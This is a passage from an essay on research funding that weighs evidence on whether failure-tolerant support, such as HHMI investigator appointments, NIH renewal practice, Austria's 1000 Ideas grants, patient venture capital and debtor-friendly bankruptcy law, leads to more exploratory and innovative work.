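The timing fits exploration rather better than extra money. The two groups' output did not visibly diverge until four to five years after the appointment. A scientist who starts a new line of work has to learn techniques and get through failed experiments before publishing anything good, so we would expect a delay. Extra money would presumably have raised output sooner if laboratories had spent it on work already under way, although they would also have needed time to recruit and train people. A funder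 who reviewed the whole programme after three years would have concluded that it made no difference.

### How forgiving was the first review?

Most of these investigators had five-year terms, so their first review came at about the time their output was starting to exceed that of the NIH grantees. The first review ended 15.5% of the appointments, fewer than the second, and the two together ended about 39%.

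Azoulay and colleagues also found that a scientist's publications since the appointment predicted renewal at the second review but not at the first. This is the study's best evidence that HHMI tolerated early failure in practice, because it concerns the panels' decisions rather than HHMI's description of itself. However, the 15.5% who were terminated amount to only about eleven people, and with so few terminations the study could easily have missed a moderate link between achievement and renewal. It is therefore safer to conclude that the panels gave results less weight at the first review than at the second, rather than no weight.

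The lenient first review did more to lengthen the horizon than the formal term did. The paper describes the typical R01 as lasting only three years, but Ricón points out that fewer than 10% of R01s are that short. A five-year HHMI term is therefore not much longer than many NIH grants. The difference lies in what came next. An investigator with a five-year term who failed the first review had seven years of funding in total, counting the two-year phase-out. One who passed could count on at least twelve. With a 15.5% chance of failing, a new investigator could expect a minimum of

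0.155 × 7 + 0.845 × 12 ≈ 11.2 years

By contrast, Ricón puts the chance of renewing an R01 at around 30%. NIH-funded scientists often hold more than one grant and can reapply after a rejection, so they do not necessarily lose their laboratories when one grant ends. But they cannot plan a decade ahead based on a single award.

### Did HHMI just pick the right people?

Propensity weighting can make the groups alike only in ways that the researchers measured. HHMI's judges had more information, because they read the candidates' papers and had the views of other scientists. Ricón argues that such impressions probably had a large influence on the decision. The statistical model explains only 16% of the variation in who was appointed, and he doubts that the other 84% was chance.

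He compares the problem to picking fund managers. Suppose two scientists have each published four top-1% papers in the past five years, but only one is good enough to keep this up, while the other would normally publish two and got lucky. Their publication counts are the same, but someone who has read their work closely may be able to tell them apart. Suppose HHMI appoints the first, and the second becomes the comparison. Over the next five years, the first publishes four top-1% papers and the second publishes two. In the study, HHMI would appear to have doubled the first scientist's output, even though the appointment changed nothing.

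This is an extreme case, since it requires HHMI's judges to be right about everyone, but the data do show something like it. The comparison group produced fewer top papers after the comparison began, and Ricón notes that the paper does not explain why. Reweighting can make the problem worse because it gives the most weight to prize winners with exceptional recent records, who are the most likely to have been lucky.

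The study's alternative estimate, from simple difference-in-differences, also points to a smaller effect on top-1% papers, about 43%, which is less than half the preferred 97%. Ricón adds that Azoulay and colleagues consider the method behind the 97% more vulnerable to bias from trends that existed before the appointment. The 43% could still be biased by selection, since HHMI may have chosen people who were about to improve, but it is a better starting point for a funder than the 97%.

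Azoulay and colleagues anticipated and responded to much of this. They interviewed senior HHMI administrators to learn what the judges looked for, and built the selection model around those criteria. They also considered whether the judges could spot scientists who were eager to explore before this showed in their publications, but pointed out that the two groups were similar at the outset in the novelty of their topics and the range of journals citing them.

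The paper's own theory weakens that answer. If NIH funding discourages exploration, scientists who want to explore will have held back while they depended on that funding. Their early papers would look as conventional as everyone else's, but a good interviewer might still notice that they wanted to explore.

They also answer that similar people sat on the panels for the early-career prizes, so HHMI's judges were unlikely to be much better at recognising explorers. This is partly convincing, but the prize panels chose people who had only just opened their laboratories, while HHMI's judges could see several more years of independent work.

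They also doubted that explorers had sought out HHMI, since scientists could not apply directly. Ricón replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and could choose nominees to match. HHMI has since opened its competitions to direct applications, so self-selection would be a larger problem in a study of more recent investigators.

The late divergence in output is perhaps a better answer than any of these. If the prize winners had owed their earlier output merely to luck, it should have dropped straight away, and the gap should have opened as soon as papers begun after the appointment came out. A gap that takes four or five years to appear is easier to explain by something HHMI did. The delay does not rule out selection, because abler scientists may also pull ahead gradually over their careers.

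In the paper, Azoulay and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a subtler form of selection, in which elite judges recognise the scientists who are going to push the field forward. Ricón accepts that the data are compatible with a large effect of HHMI funding. They disagree about how far the evidence should move someone who did not already believe in funding people over projects. The paper had more than 400 citations when Ricón wrote, but he found no attempt to challenge its result. Later work has tested particular explanations of the gap, such as prestige, but has not re-estimated the main effect with better data on how HHMI chose its investigators.

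### Money, prestige and better trainees

Even if HHMI caused the whole difference, tolerance for failure may not be the reason. In *Fund People, not Projects V*, a later Nintil post, Ricón notes that finding a causal effect would not show whether the size of the award or the prospect of longer funding produced it.

HHMI investigators had much larger budgets than the prize winners. Their NIH funding fell from 1.35 times the prize winners' average before the appointment to 0.82 times over the whole career, but HHMI's money more than made up for this. Azoulay and colleagues found that the two groups produced about the same number of papers per dollar.

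If HHMI and NIH funding produce the same number of papers per dollar, the difference in top papers per dollar depends on which estimate is right. By the preferred estimates, each HHMI paper was about 42% more likely to be in the top 1%, so HHMI would produce about 42% more top papers per dollar. But if HHMI funding increases the number of top-1% papers by 43%, barely more than the 39% increase in all papers, the two systems would produce about the same number of top papers per dollar. This second calculation is only a rough guide because it mixes results from two methods, but it shows that much of the case for HHMI's efficiency depends on the higher estimate. A more direct test would compare portfolios of equal cost, as NIH did when it evaluated its own Pioneer Award.

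Average output per dollar may also differ from what an extra dollar would produce. If returns to money diminish, a large laboratory should produce fewer papers per dollar than a small one. HHMI laboratories apparently didn't produce fewer, which could mean that HHMI's patience offset the diminishing returns, or that HHMI had found people who were unusually good at using money.

Prestige is another rival explanation, because other scientists may cite a paper more readily when they see that an HHMI investigator wrote it. Azoulay later helped to test this using papers published shortly before their authors joined HHMI, since an appointment can't improve a paper that already exists. Grant reports in *The HHMI Bump* that these papers received 12% more citations than expected. The comparison covered more than 3,600 papers by 424 HHMI investigators and an equal number by scientists without the honour.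 The increase was larger for papers in new areas of research or in less prominent journals, where readers presumably had fewer other signs of a paper's quality.

A 12% increase in citations can produce a larger increase in top-1% papers, because it lifts papers that were just below the threshold above it. Among highly cited papers, the number that exceed a given citation count is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that count. On that assumption, 12% more citations would mean 1.12² ≈ 1.25 times as many papers in the top 1%, even if the research were unchanged. If papers written after the appointment got the same boost, prestige could account for over half of the 43% estimate and about a quarter of the 97% estimate. Prestige would not explain why investigators also published more papers or changed their keywords.

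HHMI investigators trained an average of 1.13 scientists who later won early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 for the prize-winner group, according to MIT News. HHMI laboratories may have been better places to learn. The difference could also reflect where ambitious students and postdoctoral researchers chose to work, since those who want to explore have good reason to choose a laboratory with secure funding. Azoulay and colleagues think this kind of sorting is more plausible than sorting among the investigators.

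A funder might not object to this, since attracting good people is one benefit of patient funding. But it becomes a problem if the programme expands, because outstanding trainees are limited in number, and if every laboratory had HHMI's terms, they would have no special reason to join the ones that have them now. The same is largely true of prestige. Some of HHMI's advantage may therefore be drawn away from other laboratories, and a comparison of the two groups would count it twice, as a gain for HHMI and as a loss for the prize winners.

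### Why the study cannot say which provision matters

All 73 investigators got HHMI's forgiving terms, a larger budget and the HHMI name together. *NIH Peer Review* (2012), an essay by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso on reforming NIH, includes detailed feedback from reviewers in the package. In Manso's model, such feedback also aids exploration. No investigator had HHMI's budget with NIH's strict renewals, or the reverse, so statistical adjustment cannot separate the effects of the individual provisions.

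Only the length of the term varied, and comparing people with different terms doesn't help much. Term length depended on academic rank, so this would also compare junior with senior scientists, and only about 22 people had a term other than five years.

The working paper also compared HHMI investigators with 92 scientists who held NIH's MERIT awards, which extend a successful grant for up to ten years without a new competition. According to MIT News, HHMI investigators had about as many top-5% papers as the MERIT group and 50% more in the top 1%. They had about twice as many top-5% papers as the prize winners and nearly three times as many in the top 1%. The gap with the MERIT group may be smaller because MERIT holders already had the long horizon and so had less to gain from HHMI, or because NIH gives the awards to people with outstanding records, who were stronger competition. These figures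 are raw totals, without the weighting, so they don't show which explanation is right.

Outside HHMI, long grants also tend to be large. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, examined more than 220,000 grants to major American universities and found that each extra year came with about $500,000 more in total. Fewer than 1.5% of the grants were both longer than six years and smaller than $1 million, so researchers have almost no cases in which to study the effect of more time without more money.

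Myers and Tham avoided this problem by asking professors how they would respond to a hypothetical grant whose size and length varied at random. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing work and less likely to try unrelated projects. If that is right, money alone would not explain why HHMI investigators changed subject. But the effects were small. Making a grant 15 to 30% longer or larger changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. If this scaled up evenly, doubling the length would change it by about seven points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 in funding for an extra year.

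Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant affects who applies more than what the recipients then do. Applied to HHMI, this would favour Ricón's reading over that of Azoulay and colleagues. But the study is not a close test of the HHMI case, because people may misjudge what they would do with a grant they do not have, and the hypothetical grant changed only money and time. It included no promise to forgive a bad result and no soft landing, so the study leaves open whether failure tolerance itself changes behaviour.

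Azoulay told MIT News in 2009 that the paper did not mean NIH should turn itself into HHMI, and called it "the first word on the topic, not the last". Short, narrow grants also pay for the incremental work that makes breakthroughs useful, and he considered the right mix of exploration and exploitation an open question. *NIH Peer Review*, which he co-wrote, calls for policy experiments, and Ricón likewise wants funders to assign some grants at random.

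A funder could do this by choosing a larger group of qualified scientists than it can support on the best terms, giving them all the same budget, and using a lottery to decide which of them get a lenient first review or a guaranteed soft landing. The lottery would remove the selection effect, and the equal budgets would hold money constant. If the HHMI pattern held, a trial that measured results by publications would probably show no difference for the first four or five years.

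## Do longer or more forgiving grants have the same effect elsewhere in science?

Studies elsewhere in science support part of the HHMI result. NIH reviewers favour safe work, professors take up new subjects once they have tenure, and a small Austrian programme that openly accepts failure attracts unusual ideas. But a longer grant seems to change little by itself, and professors publish fewer highly cited papers after tenure.

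Only a survey experiment isolates the effect of grant length, because it varied time and money separately. Research on tenure comes closest to isolating the effect of job security. NIH's renewal records and the evaluations of whole funding programmes isolate neither effect, because they compare people who differ in several ways at once.

### How NIH reviewers treat risky work

Manso's model predicts that researchers will avoid risky work if they expect to lose their funding after a failure. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) tested whether NIH panels treat risky work worse than safe work, which the HHMI study did not do. It used records of 103,164 R01 grant cycles from 1980 to 2015 and looked at whether NIH renewed each grant when its cycle ended. A cycle is the period of funding that follows one competitive review.

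NIH renewed 45.2% of all grant cycles and 40.4% of first cycles, while 84.5% of the HHMI investigators passed their first review. The NIH figures count scientists who never applied for renewal as not renewed, so the panels were less strict than these rates suggest, although Azoulay and Greenblatt expect that most grantees did apply.

They could not see the proposals, so they judged how risky each grant was from the papers it had produced. Scientists do not agree on what risk in research means, and they therefore used four measures:

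- **Extreme tail outcomes** is the distance in citation rank between a grant's most cited and least cited papers.
- **Disruption** is high when later papers cite the work but not the older papers it built on.
- **Pivoting** is the share of keyword pairs in the grant's papers that the investigator had not used in the previous five years.
- **Standing out** is the share of keyword pairs that appear in no other funded proposal from the same review panel and year.

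The analysis adjusts for the investigator's age, degree, gender, citations and past funding, and for the review panel. The table shows how far the renewal rates of the safest and riskiest tenths differ, in percentage points, from the rate for the grants in between. For disruption, the tenths come from ranking each grant's most disruptive paper against all biomedical papers of that year.

| Measure of risk | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
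|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

The gaps are large next to a renewal rate of 45%, but on every measure the safest grants gained more than the riskiest lost. For disruption, the safest grants' gain makes up four fifths of the gap. If the association is causal, a scientist with an ordinary record who moved into the riskiest tenth by changing subject would lose only 2.8 percentage points in the chance of renewal. The average NIH project grant paid about $580,000 in 2021. At that rate a four-year renewal is worth about $2.3 million, so the expected loss from changing subject is about $65,000. That might deter a scientist who is undecided between two projects, but probably not one who strongly believes in the new idea.

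Azoulay and Greenblatt do not claim to have shown cause and effect. A wide spread of citations can come from one very weak paper, so panels may have penalized poor work rather than risk. A scientist who changes subject might also apply for a new grant instead of renewing the old one, and this would count as a failure to renew. But the penalty for pivoting was about as large when the original proposal had already departed from the scientist's earlier work. In those cases, NIH had approved the change of direction and was still less likely to renew the grant after the scientist made it.

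The data also leave out grants that produced no papers, which include the clearest failures. The true penalty for risk could therefore be larger, and the results provide little evidence of how NIH treats scientists who publish nothing from a grant. The data cover only proposals that NIH had already funded, but a project like Capecchi's gene targeting would usually have faced its strictest review earlier, at the first application. In 2015, NIH funded 16.1% of applications for new R01-type grants and 34.5% of applications for renewal.

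### New subjects earned a reward

Many studies treat novelty as a sign of risk, but Azoulay and Greenblatt measured the two separately. They defined novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere in the biomedical literature within the past three years. NIH renewed novel grants more often, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risky grants. The penalty for risk changed little after adjusting for novelty.

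Their examples show that novelty and risk don't always go together. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, contrary to the accepted view that stress and acid caused them. The idea was novel, but the test was simple. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. Judah Folkman's early research on how tumours depend on new blood vessels was much harder to build on, and few scientists took it up for over a decade. By then, follow-on work might no longer have counted as novel, although it was still risky.

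NIH panels therefore seem to like subjects that are new to everyone but distrust subjects that are new only to the applicant. HHMI investigators no longer depended on this review, which discourages scientists from changing subject but not from pursuing novel ones. This could explain why they changed their keywords but hardly moved to newer ones, though their larger laboratories may also have contributed.

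The difference between novelty and risk also matters when a funder writes a call for proposals. Asking for novel work may attract fashionable projects that are unlikely to fail, and NIH already rewards such projects.

### Is the penalty too large?

A funder can have good reasons to set a higher bar for risky projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt mention that scientists may be overconfident about their own ideas and that some failures teach nobody anything. Risk also does not guarantee a larger reward. The Human Genome Project, for example, was both very likely to succeed and very valuable. Azoulay and Greenblatt assume that riskier projects have higher potential value, but they acknowledge that there is little evidence on how risk and reward are related in science.

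On that assumption, a funder should tolerate the most risk when it knows least about a project's potential value, because it then learns the most from trying the project. Azoulay and Greenblatt found roughly the reverse. On most measures, the penalty was larger for scientists with their first R01 or early in their careers, and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, although the estimates for Academy members are imprecise because there are few of these scientists. The penalty was also larger in more novel areas of research, but this was clear only for pivoting and standing out.

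Part of this has an innocent explanation. A panel that knows little about an applicant has to rely more on the last few years of papers, so any apparent weakness in them counts for more. The result is still awkward for young scientists, who often have to move away from their mentor's subject to show independence.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also use a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed for discrimination. If an employer holds one group to a higher hiring standard, the people it hires from that group will outperform their colleagues. Likewise, if NIH sets a higher bar for risky grants, the risky grants that pass should do better than the safe ones. Patents did cite papers from the renewed cycle of risky grants more often. This held for all four measures, but for extreme tail outcomes the result reversed after adjusting for the first cycle's productivity.

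The test compares averages, but a funder deciding whether to lower the bar for risky work needs to know about the grants that only just passed or failed. A few risky grants that led to widely used drugs could raise the average even if the weakest risky grant that NIH renewed was no better than the weakest safe one. The evidence that NIH favours safe work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it favours safe work too much.

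### More time for the same money

A penalty at renewal should matter less if the renewal is further away. The most direct test of this is Myers and Tham's survey experiment, in which longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. The hypothetical grant could pay for any research and could not be extended. Each professor chose from five possible responses to it: pursue riskier projects, work faster, study less familiar subjects, expand current projects, or make results more accurate and reliable. Myers and Tham set the grant's terms at random, so differences between professors cannot explain the average effect of grant length.

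Longer grants also led professors, tenured or not, to put less emphasis on speed, as did larger grants. Myers and Tham infer that much of the racing in science is for funding. Neither more time nor more money made professors focus more on accuracy or reliability.

To find out how much professors value time, they assumed that a grant of amount *A* lasting *D* years is worth

value = *A*^γ × *D*^(1 − γ)

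multiplied by a constant for each professor. They estimated γ at about 0.8, so a 1% larger grant is worth about four times as much as a 1% longer one. An extra year is then worth

(1 − γ) / γ × *A* / *D* = 0.25 × *A* / *D*

or a quarter of the grant's annual budget. Someone with $1 million over five years would be about equally happy with $950,000 over six.

In this calculation, the professor has an extra year to spend roughly the same sum, so the annual budget falls from $200,000 to about $158,000. A longer HHMI term, by contrast, adds another year of full funding. The low value that professors put on time is therefore weak evidence of what they would pay for a promise that their laboratory will still have a budget in year six. In 2015, NIH introduced a grant with the same trade-off, offering more time but less money, to encourage scientists to pursue new directions. Researchers' reactions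 were mixed.

One possible explanation for the difference between tenured and untenured professors is that an assistant professor three years from a tenure decision still faces that decision with a seven-year grant. The grant postpones the funder's review but not the university's, which may punish failure just as severely. Myers and Tham suggest that job security and long grants work best together, but add that tenured professors may also have enough reputation and resources to take risks. They did not assign tenure at random, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

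This also matters for the HHMI study, because most of its investigators were associate professors when HHMI appointed them. That rank usually comes with tenure, so many of them probably had job security from their universities before HHMI gave them a long horizon. The same terms might help younger scientists less.

Funders could still have considerable influence despite the small effects in the survey. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a separate survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private programme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. The changes they mentioned included more ambitious programmes, new topics and hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed. These scientists were not a random sample, and they were asked about removing funders' demands altogether, which is a far larger change than making a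 grant 15 to 30% longer.

### What professors do after tenure

Tenure gives professors job security without a larger research budget, so researchers can use it to study the effect of security separately from that of money. A 2025 study by Tripodi and co-authors in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared professors' research before and after tenure. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* reports that about two-thirds of professors took up at least one new subject in the first five years after tenure, and that their work became more novel. But fewer of their papers were among the top 5% by citations. Professors also tended to publish their single most cited paper before tenure, even after the researchers adjusted for age.

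The increase in exploration fits Manso's theory, but the fall in highly cited papers is the opposite of what Azoulay and colleagues found at HHMI. Some of the fall could come from how universities award tenure. Suppose every professor has a 30% chance of publishing a hit in any five-year period, and a university gives tenure to everyone with a hit and to half of those without one. Then 46% of the tenured group had a hit in the five years before tenure (0.30 / 0.65), but only 30% will have one in the next five. The hit rate falls by a third even though nobody has changed how they work. Adjusting for age does not remove this effect.

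Tenure also differs from an HHMI appointment in that a tenured professor keeps the job with or without further breakthroughs, while an HHMI investigator must pass a stricter second review. Tenure is therefore closer to the fixed wage in Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand experiment, where participants on a fixed wage explored less carefully than those rewarded for late success. If the comparison holds for scientists, protection encourages them to try new things, but they also need a reason to make those things work.

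New work may also take longer to attract citations, which would make research after tenure look worse than it is. Tenure usually comes with other changes, such as more committee work, so even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of job security.

### A short grant that accepts failure

Austria's 1000 Ideas programme offers forgiving but short grants. It funds early-stage research that ordinary review would probably reject, and its guidance for applicants states that the "courage to fail" matters more than the project's chances of success. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compares these grants with the standard grants of the same funder, the Austrian Science Fund (FWF). A 1000 Ideas grant provides up to €175,000 for 24 months, while standard grants last 48 months and have no fixed funding limit.

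The programme relies on universities to protect researchers' careers. Applicants must already hold at least a half-time post that the grant does not pay for, and they cannot use the money to employ PhD students, whose prospects might depend on a single project. A researcher whose idea fails therefore still has a salary and usually other work to return to. Much the same security seemed to make longer grants effective in Myers and Tham's survey.

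The evaluation found that citations varied more for the funded researchers' work than for the work of people with standard grants, as we would expect if the funded researchers took more risks. The table shows the standard deviation of citations in the years after the funding decision, adjusted for field and each author's usual citation level.

| | 1000 Ideas | Standard grants |
|---|---|---|
| Funded applicants | 3.01 | 2.45 |
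| Unfunded applicants | 2.97 | 2.52 |

Vingre and colleagues attribute the wider spread to the programme's funding because the difference between the two groups of unfunded applicants was not statistically significant. But that difference was 0.45, about four fifths of the 0.56 difference between the funded groups, and applicants whom 1000 Ideas rejected had almost as wide a spread as those it funded. The programme seems to have attracted unusual researchers more than it changed how they worked, much as Myers and Tham would predict.

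There is better evidence that the grant itself made research more novel. Compared with their earlier work, funded researchers combined fields in unusual ways more often after the award than unfunded applicants did. Some projects also had striking results. In one, switching off a single gene raised the survival of mice with cerebral malaria from 0% to 100%.

About a fifth of grantees said their original approach had failed, which is low for a programme that expects a high probability of failure. The share may be low partly because researchers who hope for further funding have reason to describe their results favourably. Nearly two-thirds of grantees said their projects had produced valuable insights even when the initial hypothesis was not supported.

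The selection process may also have screened out some riskier projects. In a survey, 31% of grantees strongly agreed that their project challenged core assumptions in their field, compared with 38% of unfunded applicants. But only about 62% of grantees and 29% of unfunded applicants responded, so the difference may not mean much.

Grantees had gone on to win €47.5 million from other sources, nearly three times the €16.3 million the fund spent on the programme. Vingre and colleagues count this as money the programme attracted. Some of it would probably have gone to the same researchers anyway, since they were already successful enough to hold university posts and win a competition that funded about 7% of applicants.

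A less biased estimate may be possible later, because the fund draws lots among some of the proposals that its jury considers worth funding. Comparing winners with losers would remove the selection effect, but there are too few of them so far for a precise estimate. Even a larger lottery would show only the combined effect of the short term, small budget and tolerance of failure, since every winner gets all three. FWF plans to keep 1000 Ideas as a separate programme.

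### Holding the budget constant

Differences in money complicate the Austrian comparison, as they do the HHMI one. NIH tried to deal with this when it evaluated its Pioneer Award, which funds individual scientists with bold ideas. The current award provides $700,000 a year in direct costs, according to NJIT's *NIH Director's Pioneer Award (DP1 Clinical Trial Optional)*. NIH commissioned the Science and Technology Policy Institute to compare the 35 scientists who won the award between 2004 and 2006 with four other groups.

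One comparison group was R01 grants matched to the Pioneer awards. Another was randomly selected R01s with the same total funding as the awards, which shows what NIH could have bought with the same money. If Pioneer winners outperformed single R01s but not R01s of equal total cost, money alone could explain their success. The evaluators also included finalists who had not won the award. These finalists are a better check on selection than ordinary grant holders because they had impressed the same judges, although the judges still preferred the winners.

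The fourth group was 39 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 2005. NIH pointed out in a briefing on the evaluation that the prospect of renewing an HHMI award may make long, risky projects more appealing. Pioneer winners also receive generous funding for bold work, so comparing them with HHMI investigators comes closer to isolating the effect of possible renewal than comparing either group with R01 holders. But different judges chose the two groups, and with fewer than 40 people in each, one or two exceptional scientists could determine the result.

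## Does tolerance for failure make companies more innovative?

Companies produce more patents, and more heavily cited ones, when their investors have a record of staying with struggling ventures. The evidence on legal protection for borrowers and employees is more divided, with some studies finding that it encourages innovation and others finding that lenders respond by lending less or that protected employees work less. Studies of companies generally have larger samples than comparisons of research grants, and some use legal changes that the companies did not choose. Their main weakness is that they rely on patents, which capture only part of what scientists would call a breakthrough.

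### How long investors stay with failing ventures

Venture capital firms fund young companies in stages and decide at each round whether to continue. Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, measured each venture capital firm's failure tolerance by how long it had kept funding earlier ventures that eventually failed. They then looked at the patents of companies that the firm later backed and that went public.

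The measure is indirect because, as Tian and Wang (2010) explain in an earlier version of the paper, the data show whether an investor continued but not whether the venture had missed its targets. Successful ventures can't be used to measure patience, since only some of them struggled first. A venture that failed had probably disappointed its investors for some time before they gave up, so how long they funded it gives some idea of their patience.

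Larger investments count for more in the average. If a venture capital firm put $2 million into one failed company over one year and $6 million into another over three years, its score is (2 × 1 + 6 × 3) / 8 = 2.5 years. The records cover companies that received venture capital between 1980 and 2006. Tian and Wang counted a company as failed if its investors had written it off or if it raised no money in the ten years after its last round. They used each investor's score from when it first invested in a company, so the company's later success could not have affected the score.

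Companies with more tolerant investors produced significantly more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. The result also held under other measures of tolerance.

### Patience or poor judgement?

An investor may stay with a failing venture because it is patient or because it is slow to recognise failure. The model behind the measure does not separate the two. In it, the investor starts with an estimate *m* of what an average venture is worth and then receives signals about how far this one differs from the average. After *n* signals with an average of *d*, the investor's estimate is

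*m* + *d* × *nw* / (1 + *nw*)

where *w* is how informative the investor thinks each signal is, relative to what it knew at the start. The investor stops when the estimate falls below zero.

Suppose the average venture is worth $1 million and every signal about one particular venture implies a value $3 million below average. An investor with *w* = 1 lowers its estimate to −$0.5 million after the first signal and stops. An investor with *w* = 0.2 still values the venture at $0.5 million after the first signal and $0.14 million after the second, and stops only after the third.

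The tolerant investor in this model therefore thinks that early bad news means little. Tian and Wang take no position on which investors are more correct, because they assume that nobody knows how reliable the early signals are.

Other evidence makes incompetence less likely as the main explanation. Tian and Wang found that established venture capital firms are more tolerant than inexperienced ones, which are more likely to be short of capital or worried about their reputations. But experienced investors may also be better at choosing companies, which would make them look more tolerant even if they were no more forgiving of failure. In the model, if the average venture were worth $1.8 million, even the investor with *w* = 1 would wait for a second signal.

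### Did tolerant investors choose better companies?

Tian and Wang tested for this in several ways. One was to compare companies that had the same lead investor at different times, when the investor's tolerance score had changed. This removes any permanent difference in investors' ability to choose companies, and the estimated effect of tolerance became stronger.

An investor's score can rise simply with age, which weakens the comparison. A venture capital firm that opened five years ago cannot have funded a company for ten years before it failed. Tian and Wang therefore also adjusted for each investor's past experience and knowledge of the industry, and the effect again became stronger.

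They also tested whether the score measured patience or merely identified investors with promising companies. They reasoned that patience should matter most where early setbacks are common, while having promising companies should matter most where such companies most reliably succeed. As the patience explanation predicted, the effect was stronger for ventures that started in recessions or received venture capital at an early stage, and in industries where innovation is difficult, such as drugs. In the first version of the paper, Tian and Wang (2009) found no effect among late-stage ventures.

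This is good evidence for patience, but investors' skill at choosing companies could produce some of the same pattern. An early-stage drug company has little record for outsiders to assess, so an investor's private judgement may be especially valuable there.

The 2009 version also reports that the effect lasted long after the investors had sold their shares, particularly if they had invested early. Tian and Wang suggest that founders adopted their investors' attitude to failure and made it part of the company's culture. But a company that was better from the start would also have stayed more innovative after its investors left.

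### The companies that never went public

The sample includes only companies that reached a public offering. *From Failure to Innovation* (Zhang, 2025) therefore describes the result as "conditional on success", and cites an estimate that about 40% of venture-backed start-ups fail. Tian and Wang used failed companies to score investors' tolerance for failure, but did not weigh the losses from those failures against the patents of the successful companies.

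The extra money a tolerant investor spends on failures could change the conclusion. Suppose a failure costs a strict investor $3 million and a tolerant one $6 million, while a success costs either of them $13 million. If one venture in ten succeeds, the strict investor spends $40 million per success and the tolerant one $67 million. The tolerant investor's successful companies would then need 68% more patents to match the strict investor's patents per dollar. But if a second venture in every ten succeeds because the investor is patient, the tolerant investor spends only $37 million per success. Tolerance would then be worth the extra money even if the successful companies were no more innovative.

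The sample also leaves out ventures that never received funding. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue, using a theoretical model, that investors who commit to tolerating failure will refuse to fund some of the most radical projects. A study of funded companies cannot detect this effect.

Failed ventures can still be useful to a funder that learns from them. Zhang studied 40,599 American start-ups whose investors had exited, including 7,808 with money from the investment arms of established companies. Among these 7,808, the failed start-ups had a larger share of their patents in fields new to the parent company than the successful ones did. Parent companies were more likely to cite such patents from failed start-ups, and they often bought the patents and hired the inventors. They tended to move into neighbouring or broader fields rather than repeat what the start-up had tried.

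Zhang argues that this is why corporate investors are better able to tolerate failure than ordinary venture capital firms, which invest mainly for financial returns. But the parent companies got this knowledge from start-ups that had closed. Their gains are a reason to fund risky ventures and to keep the people and results afterwards. An investor that stopped early could also make these gains, provided the venture had run long enough for the investor to learn from it.

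### Bankruptcy law and the cost of forgiveness

An investor that chooses to be patient may differ from others in many other ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of patience. Changes in bankruptcy law avoid some of this problem because they apply to every company in a country. Some laws let creditors take control of a company that cannot pay its debts, which often leads to its closure. Others let the owners keep control and continue operating. Acharya and Subramanian argue in *Bankruptcy Codes and Innovation* (2008) that laws favoring creditors discourage innovation, because risky companies are more likely to get into financial trouble and lose more when creditors close them too soon.

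The study used American patents granted to foreign companies between 1978 and 2002. During that period, twelve countries changed creditors' rights, which the study scores from 0 to 4. The table shows the estimated effects of these changes compared with countries that made none.

| | Creditors' rights weakened | Creditors' rights strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 10.7% more | 9.7% fewer |
| Citations to those patents | 15.4% more | 13.3% fewer |
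| Companies with patents | 9.2% more | 8.4% fewer |

The two columns come from the same estimates. The statistical model assumes that strengthening creditors' rights exactly reverses the effect of weakening them, so the two effects multiply to about 1 (1.107 × 0.903). The results therefore don't show separately that forgiving laws helped and that strict ones did harm.

The effect did not appear until two years after a reform, which is roughly how long new research would take to produce patent applications. It was also larger in industries that patent heavily. Both patterns fit the theory. However, countries had different reasons for their reforms. Canada wanted to save jobs, and India was protecting companies that could not compete with foreign firms, so neither was trying to promote innovation. Israel was trying to encourage entrepreneurs, and Finland changed its law during a deep recession,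 along with its rules on foreign ownership and accounting. With only twelve countries, a few cases like Israel and Finland could affect the result considerably. The manuscript is also inconsistent about Britain, which it lists among the countries that strengthened creditors' rights even though it describes the 1985 British reform as a weakening.

Forgiving laws can also make loans more expensive or harder to get. Founders of small companies often have to pledge their own homes or savings to borrow. Suppose a lender lends $100 to a company with a 30% chance of failing, and would recover $50 from the founder if it failed. To break even, the lender must ask for $121 if the company survives. If the law protects all of the founder's property, the lender must ask for $143 or refuse the loan.

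In *Debtor Rights, Credit Supply, and Innovation*, Cerqueiro and co-authors compared personal bankruptcy rules across regions of the United States and over time. Where the rules protected debtors more, small companies produced fewer patents, and the patents were of lower average quality. Their quality also varied less, whereas we would expect it to vary more if protection had encouraged people to experiment. Cerqueiro and co-authors attribute the decline to a reduced supply of outside finance.

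More recent international evidence is more favourable. *Personal Bankruptcy Law and Innovation around the World* (2025) finds that reforms in favour of debtors increased patents, citations and the number of companies obtaining their first patent. The gains came from companies that had not previously patented heavily, whose founders are the most likely to have to pledge their own property.

Diminishing returns to protection could reconcile the two studies. American law already let most failed entrepreneurs start again, so strengthening protection there may have deterred lenders more than it reassured founders. The reverse might be true of a reform in a country where bankruptcy could ruin someone for many years. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

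### Dismissal law protects success as well as failure

American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. Since the 1970s, courts in some states have made exceptions, including one for dismissals in bad faith. In *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian compared companies in states that adopted such exceptions with companies elsewhere. The good-faith exception increased patents by 12.2% a year and citations by 18.8%. The courts were not trying to promote innovation, so this is a cleaner test than most of the bankruptcy reforms provide.

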